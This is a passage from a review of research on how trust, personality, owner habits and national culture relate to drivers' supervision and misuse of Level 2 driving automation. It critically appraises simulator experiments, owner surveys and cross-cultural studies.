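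The manipulation also acted on learned trust. Researchers can't randomly assign trust propensity, so evidence about that trait will always be correlational. But the experiment does make it more believable that if a trusting disposition leads someone to expect more of a new car, they will probably watch the road less at first.

### Openness, neuroticism and technology affinity

Li and colleagues, who identified openness as a predictor of trust, tested 28 students in a Level 2 simulator. Openness covers curiosity, imagination and a liking for variety. Over 50 km of city driving, the students added numbers on a tablet and encountered 24 emergencies, such as a car braking hard just ahead. They knew that the system would fail to handle at most two of these, and that each crash would reduce their payment of up to 50 yuan by 5 yuan.

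Students who scored higher on openness trusted the car less (r = −0.53). They also glanced at the road more often (0.49), took over in more of the emergencies (0.45) and took over further from the danger (0.41). Li and colleagues suggest that open people like a mental challenge and that supervising a car while doing simple sums didn't provide one. That might explain why they disliked the experience, but it is less clear why it would make them more vigilant.

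It is also debatable whether the open students supervised better. On average, the students took over about ten times, when at most two interventions were necessary. Frequent takeovers were sensible because the students could not know which emergencies required them. But someone who intervened in all 24 emergencies would get the highest score on this measure while hardly using the automation when it was most useful.

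In *Effects of Type of Road and Driver Personality on Drivers' Automation Use*, Halama, Thüring and Brandenburg (2023) had 38 people who had never used Level 2 assistance drive a Tesla Model S around a 24 km course of rural roads and motorways north of Berlin. The drivers could switch the assistance on or off as they liked, and two experimenters in the car noted whether they used it during six stretches of about two minutes.

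Drivers with higher technology affinity handed over control in more of the stretches (r = 0.46), and drivers higher in neuroticism did so in fewer (r = −0.40). Openness, extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness were not reliably related to use. The questionnaire measured each of these broad traits with only two items, so the scores are noisy.

There was also little variation to explain. Drivers used at least the speed control in 91% of the stretches, and steering and speed control together in 70%. Technology affinity averaged 5.05 out of a maximum of 6. People who volunteer to try a Tesla probably like technology, and a sample with more reluctant drivers might show stronger relationships.

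Drivers also responded to the type of road, handing over both steering and speed in 76% of the motorway stretches but 63% of the rural ones, where the system copes less well. Halama and colleagues had explained the system's limits beforehand, so the lower use on rural roads looks like good judgement. Frequent use is a problem only if the driver stops watching. The experiment recorded use but not gaze, so it is unknown whether the drivers high in technology affinity also supervised well.

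### Trusting people and trusting cars

Tang, Lu and You (2026), in *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, studied interpersonal trust in 30 men aged 18 to 26 who had no experience of driver assistance. On a desktop simulator, each man completed 20 trials in a fully automated car, then 20 driving manually, then 20 with Level 2 assistance. Five trials in the fully automated block and five in the Level 2 block included a real hazard.

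Men who scored higher on interpersonal trust reported less trust in the automation before they drove (r = −0.42), but their braking slowed more between the manual block and the Level 2 block (r = 0.39). Tang and colleagues call this "social complacency". They suggest that people who are used to relying on others treat the car as a teammate and leave the work to it, even when they doubt its abilities.

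The idea is interesting, but the data give it little support:

- Complacent drivers should have looked less at the display they were supposed to monitor. Interpersonal trust was almost unrelated to the extra time men spent looking at the instruments at Level 2 compared with full automation (r = −0.10).
- The scoring penalised unnecessary braking at Level 2. A man who waited to be sure may have been following the rules.
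- The result depends on the statistic. A correlation based on ranks, which gives less weight to extreme scores, was 0.34 and not significant.
- Another trait, psychoticism (roughly, tough-mindedness and disregard for convention), had a stronger correlation with the same slowing (0.46).

The size of the effect is unclear as well. The regression coefficient is 0.60 for each standard deviation of interpersonal trust. If the unit is seconds, as it seems to be, this is inconsistent with the paper's other figures. Braking times had a standard deviation of 0.68 seconds at Level 2 and 0.26 seconds in manual driving, so the standard deviation of the difference between them can be at most 0.94 seconds. With a correlation of 0.39, the coefficient could not exceed about 0.37 seconds.

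Even that upper limit is smaller than the difference between the blocks. The men took 2.60 seconds on average to brake when driving by hand and 3.45 seconds at Level 2. However, the Level 2 block always came last, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. Tang and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory.

### Taking control at the wrong moment

Drivers can misuse automation by taking control unwisely, as well as by watching too little. In a simulator experiment with 46 people, an automated car was stuck behind a slow vehicle on a two-lane country road and would not overtake because fog hid the road ahead. The driver could switch the automation off and overtake, which was dangerous.

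People high in sensation seeking switched the automation off earlier, as did people high in impulsivity, the tendency to act without thinking ahead. Three ways for the car to give feedback about the automation made no difference to when people took control.

Such a driver keeps their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, so the usual measures of monitoring show no problem. A questionnaire about complacency would probably miss them too. Trust may not explain the behaviour, since a driver can believe that the car is right about the fog and still be too impatient to stay behind a tractor.

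Sensation seeking may also lead to the other kind of misuse. *The Relationship Between Sensation Seeking and Speed Choice in Road Environments*, by Louw, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues, cites a 2004 simulator experiment by Rudin-Brown and Parker on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and distance. When the system was on, high sensation seekers were more likely to take up a demanding second task. The same trait might lead a driver to look away on a dull motorway and to take back the wheel behind a slow lorry.

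Louw and colleagues studied manual driving. Among 35 people in a simulator, sensation seeking correlated at 0.63 with speed, measured near the top of each driver's range. That is remarkably high for a personality trait, but participants were told to drive as if in a hurry, which encouraged sensation seekers to speed. The correlation was weaker on riskier stretches, such as those with pedestrians near the kerb. This fits the idea of situation strength, that personality matters less when the right action is obvious, although the fog apparently did not make it obvious enough.

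By contrast, an experiment on manual driving found that higher sensation seekers tended to respond in a less risky way, though only for certain events and only for disinhibition, one of the trait's four parts. *The Effect of Driving Style on Responses to Unexpected Vehicle Cyberattacks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) exposed 32 young drivers to staged faults: a siren with no emergency vehicle in sight, flashing dashboard warnings, and a car that began weaving between lanes by itself.

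These results can be reconciled. In the fog, the driver had time to choose between waiting and taking a risk, and sensation seeking should affect that choice. When a car starts to weave, the driver isn't choosing whether to take a risk, and people who are comfortable with intense situations may stay calm. But this explanation was made after the results were known, and the cyberattack result may be a chance finding from a small sample.

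### Do the results agree?

The most consistent finding, reported in several experiments, is that more trusting drivers monitor less. The experiment that manipulated trust supports a causal link. But among Li's students, higher trust scores were associated with fewer takeovers (r = −0.44) and had no significant relationship with gaze. These students would lose money if they crashed and had just watched a video of an accident, which may have kept them watching the road regardless of how much they trusted the system. In Tang's experiment, initial trust was unrelated to the change in how much the men looked at the instruments.

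Findings on personality traits are much less consistent. The table gives correlations from the three experiments that tested several traits, with the statistically significant ones in bold. A positive correlation means less reliance on the automation in the first column of results but more reliance in the second.

| Trait | Share of emergencies in which students took over (Li and colleagues, 28 people) | Use of the assistance (Halama and colleagues, 38 people) | Slower braking at Level 2 than by hand (Tang and colleagues, 30 people) |
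|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | **0.45** | −0.05 | – |
| Neuroticism | −0.08 | **−0.40** | 0.18 |
| Extraversion | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Agreeableness | 0.16 | 0.17 | – |
| Conscientiousness | 0.30 | −0.17 | – |
| Technology affinity | – | **0.46** | – |
| Interpersonal trust | – | – | **0.39** |

No trait has a significant result in more than one column. Extraversion did not predict how often or how early the students in Li's study took over, though one might expect it to because extraverts like stimulation.

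The disagreements may not be real either. With 28 people, a correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.7. Chance could explain the difference between the openness results from Hangzhou and Berlin. The three columns also cover different behaviours, and a trait could affect whether people switch the assistance on without affecting how fast they brake.

All three teams tested many relationships on few people. Li and colleagues correlated five traits with five measures and found six significant results out of 25, when about one would be expected by chance. Five of the six involved openness, which is more reassuring than if they had been spread across different traits. But the measures overlap. How often students took over correlated at 0.94 with how early they did, so those two results are practically the same. None of the six would remain significant under the strictest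 common correction for 25 tests.

Tang and colleagues correlated six questionnaire scores with six measures of behaviour. Four of the 36 correlations were significant, compared with about two expected by chance.

As with the cognitive tests, samples this small also exaggerate the effects that reach significance. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2 requires about 190 drivers, more than five times as many as any of these three teams had.

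## Surveys and interviews of owners, including enthusiasts who test the limits

Surveys of owners reach far more people than the experiments on trust and personality did, and the owners have often used the assistance in their own cars for months or years. But researchers learn only what owners are able and willing to report.

### What 604 regular users report

*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) surveyed 604 American owners in 2021, about 200 for each of three Level 2 systems. General Motors' Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads and uses a camera to check where they are looking. Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and Tesla's Autopilot require hands on the wheel, though by 2021 some Teslas also had a camera.

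In the best-known result, 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable letting the car drive without having to watch the road. The headline of IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) goes further than this result, because people can be comfortable with something they rarely do. Depending on the system, 75% to 95% of those who said yes were comfortable doing this in free-flowing traffic on motorway-type roads, but no more than 13% were comfortable doing it in bad weather.

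Other questions were about behaviour. The table gives the percentage of users who said they did each thing at least sometimes with the system on, and the figure for unassisted driving is in brackets.

| Activity | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking away from the road for more than a few seconds | 54 (12) | 22 (10) | 44 (19) |
| Both hands off the wheel for more than a few seconds | 44 (5) | 15 (8) | 40 (14) |
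| Texting | 49 (14) | 19 (10) | 44 (18) |
| Grooming | 38 (9) | 11 (6) | 20 (9) |
| Watching videos | 5 (4) | 9 (4) | 20 (8) |
| Reading a book, magazine or newspaper | 3 (3) | 6 (4) | 18 (5) |
| Sleeping | 3 (2) | 3 (2) | 10 (6) |

Super Cruise users reported the largest increase in looking away, even though theirs was the system that relied on a camera to monitor drivers' attention. Autopilot users were the most likely to watch videos or read.

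Owners did not necessarily become wary after the car surprised them. Almost half of Autopilot users (48%) had needed to intervene suddenly because the car did something unexpected, about twice the share in the other two groups. Yet Autopilot users were far more comfortable than ProPILOT Assist users with not watching the road.

### Why the brands differ

| Owners | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Autopilot |
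|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68% | 52% | 71% |
| Under 35 | 4% | 13% | 25% |
| 55 and over | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| Answered by phone rather than online | 90% | 50% | 33% |

A Super Cruise user in 2021 was probably an older man who had chosen a Cadillac, had a system that allowed hands-free driving, and might have seen adverts in which drivers clapped along to a song. Any of these could make him more comfortable looking away from the road, and a comparison between brands does not separate their effects.

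Some explanations are easier to rule out than others. The share of men is 19 percentage points higher among Autopilot users than among ProPILOT Assist users. Even if every man and no woman were comfortable not watching the road, that would produce a gap of only 19 points, and the actual gap is 30. Age doesn't fit neatly either, since both the oldest group and the youngest gave high figures. (The 11-point gap between Super Cruise and Autopilot is less certain, because with samples this size the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 21 points.)

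General carelessness is also a poor explanation for the Super Cruise figures. Super Cruise users reported looking away about as often as ProPILOT Assist users when driving unassisted. In both groups, only 2% thought texting was safe with the system off, but 60% of Super Cruise users thought it was safe with the system on, compared with 14% of ProPILOT Assist users.

That suggests the system or its marketing has an effect, but the kind of person who buys it may also matter. Someone may pay for hands-free driving because they want to text. Mueller and colleagues accept that their data can't separate the driver's influence from the system's.

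Besides hands-free driving, the way a system responds to the driver's steering may affect how much drivers take part. ProPILOT Assist keeps centring the car while the driver steers within the lane, so the driver can share the work. When the driver steers, Autopilot's steering assistance switches off and Super Cruise's pauses, which may discourage drivers from sharing the steering.

A system's name may matter too. Nordhoff cites a study by Teoh that compared five Level 2 systems by name. People were most likely to think other activities were safe when the system was called "Autopilot". This result is closer to a test of marketing, because it concerns reactions to names rather than differences between owners.

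### Reminders and lockouts

Among Super Cruise users, 90% had received an attention reminder, compared with 84% of Autopilot users and 62% of ProPILOT Assist users. Mueller and colleagues asked those who had been doing something else at the time whether the reminder had changed their habits. About a third of the Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist users said they now did other things less, compared with only 7% of the Super Cruise users. But 19% of the Autopilot users and 10% in each of the other groups said they did them more. Mueller and colleagues suggest that some people had learned how long they could look away before the alerts escalated. Between 2% and 6% had done something to stop the reminders so that they could carry on with what they were doing.

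Super Cruise and Autopilot can also lock drivers out of the assistance for a time after they ignore warnings. Forty-four percent of Super Cruise users and 39% of Autopilot users said their system had switched off and would not restart. These figures overstate inattention because some people misunderstood the question. Of those who reported this, at least 13 of roughly 80 Autopilot users and 7 of roughly 90 Super Cruise users gave a reason unrelated to misuse, such as bad weather. Nine more Autopilot users said their hands had been on the wheel but the sensors had not detected them. More people may have misunderstood the question, since some gave no reason.

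Just over half of those who reported a lockout found it at least somewhat annoying, but most users thought lockouts help drivers pay attention, though only trials can establish whether they do.

### What owners believe about their systems

A newer survey suggests that many regular users don't know how their system works. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 owners of Tesla, GM, Ford and Nissan vehicles between August 2023 and March 2024. Most owners in every group thought their car kept centring itself while they steered within the lane, but only the Ford and Nissan systems did. Many owners of hands-on systems thought they could drive hands-free for extended periods, and some owners of hands-free systems thought they couldn't.

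These people had already passed a test in which they had to find three pieces of information in a picture of their brand's dashboard, such as whether the car was helping to steer. Of the people who said they had the system and used it, 1,491 failed, as many as passed. Some of those who failed presumably didn't own the car. Any who did were probably less well informed than those who passed, so the survey may understate how confused owners are.

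The researchers then showed the owners videos of their own brand's system operating on an empty motorway, passing a pickup truck and trailer that kept close to the lane line, and approaching the same truck as it swerved. In all three situations, Ford and Nissan owners were more likely than Tesla and GM owners to want to steer towards the side of the lane. They were also more likely to want their hands on the wheel in the two with the truck.

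This is a better comparison than the 2021 survey's, because each side includes one hands-free system and one hands-on system. Hands-free design therefore can't easily explain the result, but differences between the buyers still could. It is also odd that the design should matter when most Tesla and GM owners believed their cars had the same feature. Perhaps they had noticed steering was awkward without working out why.

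### A model of 628 owners

Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues measured drivers' personality, which neither IIHS survey did, in an online survey. They recruited drivers mainly through Tesla charging stations in the Netherlands, owners' forums, social media and Toyota's European staff. In *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?* (2023), they analysed the answers of 628 people who used a Level 2 system at least monthly.

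They used structural equation modelling, which has two parts. The first combines answers to similar questions into one underlying quantity, such as three ratings into a single measure of trust. The second estimates how these quantities affect one another along paths that the researchers choose beforehand, for instance from neuroticism to trust and from trust to use. Each path's coefficient is the number of standard deviations the outcome changes when the predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other predictors stay the same.

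| From | To | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | Perceived safety | −0.41 |
| Neuroticism | Trust | −0.18 |
| Extraversion | Trust | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Distance driven | Trust | 0.13 |
| Accidents with injuries | Trust | 0.26 |
| Car detects lane markings | Trust | 0.38 |
| Car accelerates and brakes smoothly | Trust | 0.33 |
| Trust | Use | 0.47 |
| Perceived safety | Use | 0.24 (not significant) |

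The model explained 55% of the variance in trust, 40% in perceived safety and 29% in use. Age had no reliable effect on trust or perceived safety. Men felt safer than women, but their trust in the car was not reliably higher. The result for accidents is based on few people, since 93% of respondents had never been in an accident that injured anyone.

Neuroticism has an indirect effect on use, through trust, of about −0.08 (−0.18 × 0.47). The same indirect effect is 0.06 for distance driven and 0.18 for the car's detection of lane markings. The car's performance therefore seems to matter more than the driver's personality or experience. But owners rated the performance themselves, and a trusting owner may rate the same car higher.

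The simple correlation between neuroticism and use was −0.13, compared with −0.40 in Halama's experiment with 38 first-time Tesla drivers. That experiment's small sample may fully explain the difference, but personality may also matter more on a first drive, as trust propensity probably does.

There are several reasons not to lean heavily on this model:

- It fits the data poorly. A standard index of fit was 0.83, and Nordhoff and colleagues had set 0.90 as the minimum. A smaller model without the drivers' characteristics reached 0.94.
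- Three of the five broad traits dropped out, because the two questions for each did not measure one thing well enough. Openness, which predicted monitoring among Li's students, was one of them.
- "Use" means how often people switch the assistance on, not how well they supervise it.
- The path from trust to non-driving tasks, the most relevant one for supervision, is unstable. In the smaller model it was 0.31. The results for the larger model list it twice, as 0.31 and as −0.04, and only the second figure is consistent with the 1% of variance in non-driving tasks that this model explains.

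The choice of paths also affects the conclusions. In an earlier analysis of the same survey, *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2021) found that the benefits people expected from the system were the strongest predictor of use. In the 2023 model, perceived benefits had no reliable effect on use once trust was taken into account. The two analyses selected respondents and defined some quantities differently, but the result changed too much to be a secure basis for saying what drives use.

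### Enthusiasts and their reasons for testing limits

*(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses the same 103 interviews as Nordhoff's study of why Tesla drivers switch the assistance off. Most of the drivers came from online fan communities, and 82% had access to the Full Self-Driving beta, an unfinished Level 2 system that extended the assistance from motorways to city streets. The rest had only Autopilot. The sample was 91% male, and 30% were engineers.

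Tesla chose the beta users, giving early access to people such as presidents of owners' clubs and drivers with a high "safety score", so they were not obviously reckless. Even so, 48 of the 103 interviewees talked about using Autopilot on roads or in conditions that Tesla had not designed it for, 46 about complacency or taking their eyes off the road, and 21 about driving hands-free. One reported driving 44 miles on a motorway without looking up. The counts come from one coder's reading of answers to open questions, so they don't show how common these behaviours are, even among enthusiasts.

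People had different reasons for going beyond the intended limits. Some had not known that Autopilot was meant for motorways. Others were curious, or had tried it in town and found that it seemed to work. Nordhoff describes users who briefly switched the system on after an update to see what it could now do. Nine beta users had changed their routes, partly because they wanted to help improve the system by testing its limits.

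Unlike the brand surveys, the interviews also show how the same people supervised different systems, because many of them used both. They relaxed with Autopilot but watched the beta closely. One driver had taken over 43 times on an 11-mile round trip with the beta. Another estimated giving the beta 200% of normal attention and Autopilot 80%. A fixed trait can't explain why one person supervises two systems so differently. A more likely reason is how often each system fails, although the beta also ran on busier streets, was newer to its users and came with an email from Tesla warning them against complacency.

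Two interviewees illustrate how both the car and the driver's own habits can affect whether someone reads or writes at the wheel. One had written a whole email while driving a Tesla that had no driver-facing camera, but said this was impossible in another Tesla that had one. The other read emails and presentations with Autopilot on, and had previously read a newspaper on a phone while driving a Honda Civic.

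### Does enthusiasm bring knowledge or risk?

Nordhoff and Hagenzieker (2024), in *I will raise my hand and say 'I over-trust Autopilot'*, analysed the same interviews and found that 79% of interviewees knew that Autopilot does not make the car autonomous, and 90% knew that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel while using it. People with technical backgrounds often said that software can always fail, which made them less likely to trust the system too much at first.

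Knowing the rules did not prevent misuse, perhaps partly because people did not believe that breaking them was dangerous. About 75% of the interviewees said that Autopilot had no safety issues, and 93% trusted it. One driver who correctly called it a hands-on feature kept hands on the wheel only because the car required it.

Experience can also make drivers selective about when they look away. One driver who had used Autopilot for almost three years looked away for a couple of minutes at a time, but only on straight roads with a long view ahead. This is safer than looking away at random, but the driver still relies on the car to detect whatever appears in those minutes. Learning more about the system's limits would probably not change this driver's mind.

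The interviews can't establish that technology affinity makes drivers less safe. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker did not measure affinity with a scale, and they had no comparison group of owners who simply wanted a car. Enthusiasts may also be more willing than other owners to talk with a researcher for over an hour.

The evidence on sensation seeking is weaker still. None of these owner surveys measured it, so they can't show whether sensation seekers misuse assistance more. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker cite two earlier studies in which people high in the trait trusted automation more, which is at most an indirect link to misuse. They also identified sensation seeking as a theme in their own interviews. The interviewee who had gone 44 miles without looking up also found it exciting to let the car drive a twisting road known for accidents.

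That striking case involves only one person. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker also found that words associated with sensation seeking appeared about three times as often near words for feeling unsafe as near words for feeling safe. However, the search terms for sensation seeking included "unsafe passing" and "risk taking", while those for feeling unsafe included "unsafe" and "risk", so this overlap may explain some of the association.

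### How reliable the answers are

Owners do not always give consistent answers. In the 2021 IIHS survey, 38% of Super Cruise users said they groomed themselves at least sometimes with the system on, and 9% said they did so with it off. By those answers, at least 29% groomed themselves more often with the system on, but only 11% chose grooming when the researchers asked directly which activities they did more often with it on.

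Some answers are hard to believe, such as the 6% of Autopilot users who said they slept at least sometimes while driving with the system off. A few may have meant nodding off, but careless clicking is also likely, especially as two-thirds of these users answered online. Careless answers distort the figures for rare behaviours most, so those for sleeping and reading are less reliable than those for texting.

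The wish to look responsible leads drivers to underreport misuse. In Nordhoff and colleagues' 2021 analysis, 88% of respondents agreed that they monitored their car's performance most of the time, and only 1% reported sleeping. The IIHS survey found that 10% of Autopilot users slept at least sometimes with the system on. The questions and samples differed, but a tenfold gap suggests that neither figure is a good estimate of how many drivers sleep. This bias probably doesn't explain the high Super Cruise figures, since most of those owners spoke to an interviewer by phone, where admitting misuse is presumably harder.

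Comparisons between groups in the same survey are more reliable than the percentages themselves, provided that the groups exaggerate or conceal their behaviour to a similar degree. Mueller and colleagues similarly say that they wanted to compare groups, not to estimate how common each behaviour is.

The surveys also leave out reluctant users. For the 2021 survey, Mueller and colleagues excluded 256 people who had one of the systems but never or almost never used it. The 53%, 42% and 12% figures therefore describe regular users, and they probably overstate how comfortable owners are in general, because the excluded people may include the most distrustful owners.

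Buyers are changing as well. Mueller and colleagues describe their respondents as early adopters. All of the Super Cruise users in 2021 owned Cadillacs, and 61% had the CT6, which GM marketed mainly to middle-aged and older drivers. In the 2023–24 survey, the CT6 made up only 9% of the GM vehicles, while a third were Chevrolets and GMCs, many of them pickup trucks. These shares don't exactly match the market because the researchers set quotas for large and small vehicles. But someone who gets Super Cruise with a work truck may want quite different things from it than a Cadillac buyer did in 2021.

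## Comparisons between countries and cultures

The two brand surveys covered only American owners, and drivers elsewhere may supervise differently. But a difference between two countries may not be due to the drivers, because countries also differ in their roads, the systems on sale (partly because of national rules), and how people answer questionnaires.

Differences in which cars people drive can alone produce a large gap between countries. Suppose that in each of two countries, half of brand A's drivers and a tenth of brand B's look away for long periods. If 80% of drivers in one country and 20% in the other have brand A, and the rest have brand B, the national figures are 42% and 18%, even though each brand's drivers behave the same in both countries. These numbers are invented, but American users of Super Cruise and ProPILOT Assist differed about as much as these two brands' drivers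 in whether they were comfortable not watching the road. Roads can have a similar effect. In Halama's study, first-time Tesla drivers let the car control steering and speed more often on motorways than on rural roads, so a country with more motorway driving would probably show more use.

### Acceptance in 17 countries

The European research project L3Pilot surveyed 27,970 car drivers online in 17 countries between 2019 and 2021. Overall, 57% said they intended to use a Level 3 car. The figures for Brazil come from L3Pilot's *L3 User Acceptance Survey* (2021), and those for China from Kessel (2021), a presentation at the project's final event.

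| | Brazil | China |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,057 | 1,004 |
| Intend to use a Level 3 car | 82% | 79% |
| Plan to buy one once it is available | 67% | 60% |
| Have and use adaptive cruise control | 22% | 38% |
| Have and use lane-keeping assistance | 17% | 33% |

The project also divided drivers into enthusiasts, neutrals and sceptics. In Brazil, 67% were enthusiasts and 4% were sceptics, compared with 18% and 30% in Germany, as Kessel reports. If the answers can be taken at face value, a randomly chosen Brazilian driver would be in a more favourable group than a randomly chosen German driver 64% of the time, and in a less favourable one 8% of the time.

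Experience with driver assistance doesn't explain Brazil's enthusiasm, since fewer Brazilians than Chinese used it. But the kind of person who answers online surveys may differ between countries, and survey dates can differ too. L3Pilot asked the same questions in its first two waves, in mid-2019 and early 2020, but in different countries each time, and it revised the questionnaire for the third wave.

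The more basic problem is that people were stating intentions about a kind of car almost none of them could have driven. Someone who looks forward to a car that lets them read may still supervise a Level 2 car carefully. *Social Acceptance of Automated Driving*, a comparison of Japan and Germany by Fleischer, Schippl and colleagues, points out that this literature uses "acceptance" loosely. The word can mean wanting to buy a car, approving of what it does or being willing to have it on the road, and none of these is the same as trusting it while it drives.

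### When the same answer means something different

To compare averages between countries, researchers need a scale that means the same thing in each language. This requirement is called *measurement invariance*. A common model treats each answer as

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error.

Researchers usually check invariance in three steps. First, the same items have to group together in both countries. Second, the items' loadings, which are how much the answers change as the trait rises, have to match. This makes it reasonable to compare how strongly the trait relates to something else. Third, the intercepts, which are the average answers of people whose trait score is zero, have to match as well, so that equally trusting people give the same answers on average. Researchers can safely compare the countries' average scores only if all three conditions hold.

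Drivers in countries A and B could trust their cars equally, yet those in B could answer every question half a point higher on a scale from 1 to 5 because they agree a little more readily with whatever they read.

| Statement (invented averages) | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| I trust the system | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| I am wary of the system | 3.0 | 3.5 |

A researcher who used only the first statement would conclude that drivers in B are more trusting, while one who used only the second would conclude that they are less trusting. Reversing the second statement (subtracting the answer from 6) and averaging the two gives 3.0 in both countries, so scales with equal numbers of positive and negative statements are safer for comparing countries. The half-point shift does not change correlations within each country.

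*Cross-cultural differences in the acceptance of decisions of automated vehicles* reports an online experiment in which drivers in China, Germany, Japan and the United States read short descriptions of an automated car that either overtook or stayed in its lane, and hindered another driver a lot or a little. Americans and Germans rejected the decisions that hindered someone a lot. Chinese drivers gave high ratings in every situation, with no significant differences between them. They may have found every decision acceptable, or their ratings may reflect an answering style, a tendency to rate things favourably. The American and German pattern is easier to interpret, because a general habit of agreeing can't explain why people accept one decision and reject another.

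### Türkiye and Sweden

Öztürk, Wallén Warner and Özkan (2024), in *Preferred level of vehicle automation*, surveyed 297 university students in Türkiye and 332 in Sweden. The students read descriptions of the six levels of automation and chose the one they preferred. Those in Türkiye preferred higher levels.

A habit of agreeing affects choices from a list less than it affects ratings of statements. But the Turkish students were 22 years old on average and the Swedish students 30, with the oldest Swede aged 67. The researchers recruited in Türkiye mainly through social media, lecturers and a course-credit scheme, and in Sweden by emailing people on the student register. They adjusted for age, gender and years with a licence when they analysed each country separately. They apparently did not do so when they compared the countries, judging by the 625 degrees of freedom, which equal the 629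 respondents minus the four groups compared. The result could therefore reflect age as much as nationality.

The relationships within each country are more informative. In both countries, students who said they liked to use new technology as soon as it came out preferred more automation, though the link was much stronger in Sweden. Each model combined this answer with knowledge, the control variables and one personality trait. These models explained 18% to 21% of the variance in preferences in Sweden, but only 4% to 6% in Türkiye. The Turkish sample was much more uniform in age, and relationships often look weaker in a uniform sample.

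Knowledge of automation predicted preferences in the Turkish models but not in the Swedish ones. However, Öztürk and colleagues measured knowledge by averaging the numbers of the automation levels each student had heard of, so a student who had heard only of Level 5 scored 5, while one who had heard of Levels 1 to 5 scored 3. A high score may therefore show only that a student had heard of self-driving cars and not of simpler systems.

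Personality was related to automation preferences in similar ways in both countries. Students high in extraversion or openness were keener on new technology, and keener students preferred more automation. But among students equally keen on technology, those higher in extraversion or openness preferred less automation. A trait can therefore have two opposing links with the same preference, which may help explain why studies of broad traits often disagree.

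All six scales of the personality questionnaire were also less reliable in Sweden than in Türkiye. For conscientiousness, Cronbach's alpha was 0.61 in Sweden and 0.83 in Türkiye. If the true correlation between conscientiousness and some outcome were 0.30 in both countries, measurement error in the questionnaire alone would reduce the observed correlation to about 0.23 in Sweden and 0.27 in Türkiye.

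Öztürk and colleagues suggest that the countries' road-safety records may explain some of the differences. That is possible, but Türkiye and Sweden differ in many ways, and finding out which of them matters would require surveying more countries, not just more students in these two.

### What 277 drivers in Hefei can represent

Feng, Li and colleagues (2021) surveyed 277 drivers in Hefei, China, in late 2018 for *Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China*. Drivers waiting at car service shops watched a 28-second video about automated cars, then rated how willing they would be to take over in various situations. Drivers who trusted automated cars less were more willing to take over. Drivers tended to trust the cars less if they were less accepting of the technology, were less confident in their own driving or perceived more risk.

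This survey is limited evidence of how Chinese drivers in general behave, because the respondents came from one city, were 28 years old on average, and were 82% male, although Feng and colleagues note that the share of men matches the national driving population. The video may have raised trust, because it showed an automated car avoiding two dangerous situations. The survey had no foreign comparison group, and the link between trust and reluctance to intervene is probably not specific to China, since experiments elsewhere have found that trusting drivers monitor less.

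Answers varied considerably with the situation. The average rating was 4.1 out of 5 for bad weather, 3.8 for difficult road conditions and 2.7 for being in a good mood. These figures make sense if a high score means greater willingness to take over. According to the paper, a high score means less willingness, but then drivers would be more willing to take over in a good mood than in bad weather. The direction of the scale also affects how to read other results, such as the finding that drivers under 20 were less willing to take over than older ones.

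Feng and colleagues translated a 12-item English scale of technology acceptance into Chinese and kept only nine items. This may well have improved the scale for use in Hefei, but its average scores aren't directly comparable with those from the English original.

### Trust and takeovers among Chinese and German drivers

Experiments can check whether drivers who give different answers in different countries also behave differently. In *Effects of Take-Over Requests and Cultural Background on Automation Trust in Highly Automated Driving*, Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues (2015) tested 80 Chinese and German drivers in a simulator. Both groups trusted the system more after using it than before, and takeover requests lowered their trust only temporarily. Chinese drivers reported more mistrust than German drivers.

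The Chinese drivers' greater mistrust seems to conflict with the keenness of Chinese drivers in L3Pilot's survey. A habit of agreeing could produce both results, because it would raise agreement with "I intend to use one" and with statements of mistrust. But it would also raise trust ratings, and Hergeth and colleagues report a difference only in mistrust. Perhaps the Chinese drivers did trust the car less but also agreed more readily, so the two tendencies cancelled out in the trust ratings and added up in the mistrust ratings. Hergeth and colleagues prefer to treat trust and mistrust as separate attitudes, which would allow a driver to have a lot of both.

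The drivers' ratings were unrelated to their behaviour, and this result matters more for safety. The greater mistrust among Chinese drivers is therefore not evidence that they supervised more closely or took over sooner.

### Takeovers in Seattle and Ljubljana

*Take-Over Time* (Strle, Xing and colleagues, 2021) compared actual takeovers in Seattle and Ljubljana, Slovenia. The simulated car drove itself, but participants were told to keep monitoring it. They could also make calls, choose music or adjust the air conditioning on a screen. Near the end of the drive, the car ahead braked hard and a takeover request sounded.

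| | Seattle | Ljubljana |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 | 18 |
| Mean age | 41 | 26 |
| Doing a screen task at the request | 13 | 11 |
| Did not respond | 6 | 0 |
| Mean takeover time of those who responded | 3.31 s | 2.02 s |
| Crashed | 12 | 11 |

A gap of 1.3 seconds is large, and it excludes the six people in Seattle who never responded. Strle and colleagues suggest that the Americans may have trusted the automation more, but they did not measure trust, and the Americans were no more willing to look away. About the same share of drivers in both cities were doing a task when the takeover request came, and the Slovenians started slightly more tasks even though their drive was three minutes shorter.

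The crashes make a cultural explanation for Seattle's slower responses harder to accept. The car ahead was only 1.6 seconds away when it braked, so the Seattle drivers, who responded 1.3 seconds later than those in Ljubljana, should have crashed much more often. But among drivers who responded, 6 of 14 crashed in Seattle and 11 of 18 in Ljubljana. This could be chance, because the groups were small. However, the cities used different simulators and software, and the emergency may have been milder in Seattle or the simulated brakes stronger. A milder emergency could also explain the slower responses, since drivers tend to take over later when they have more time.

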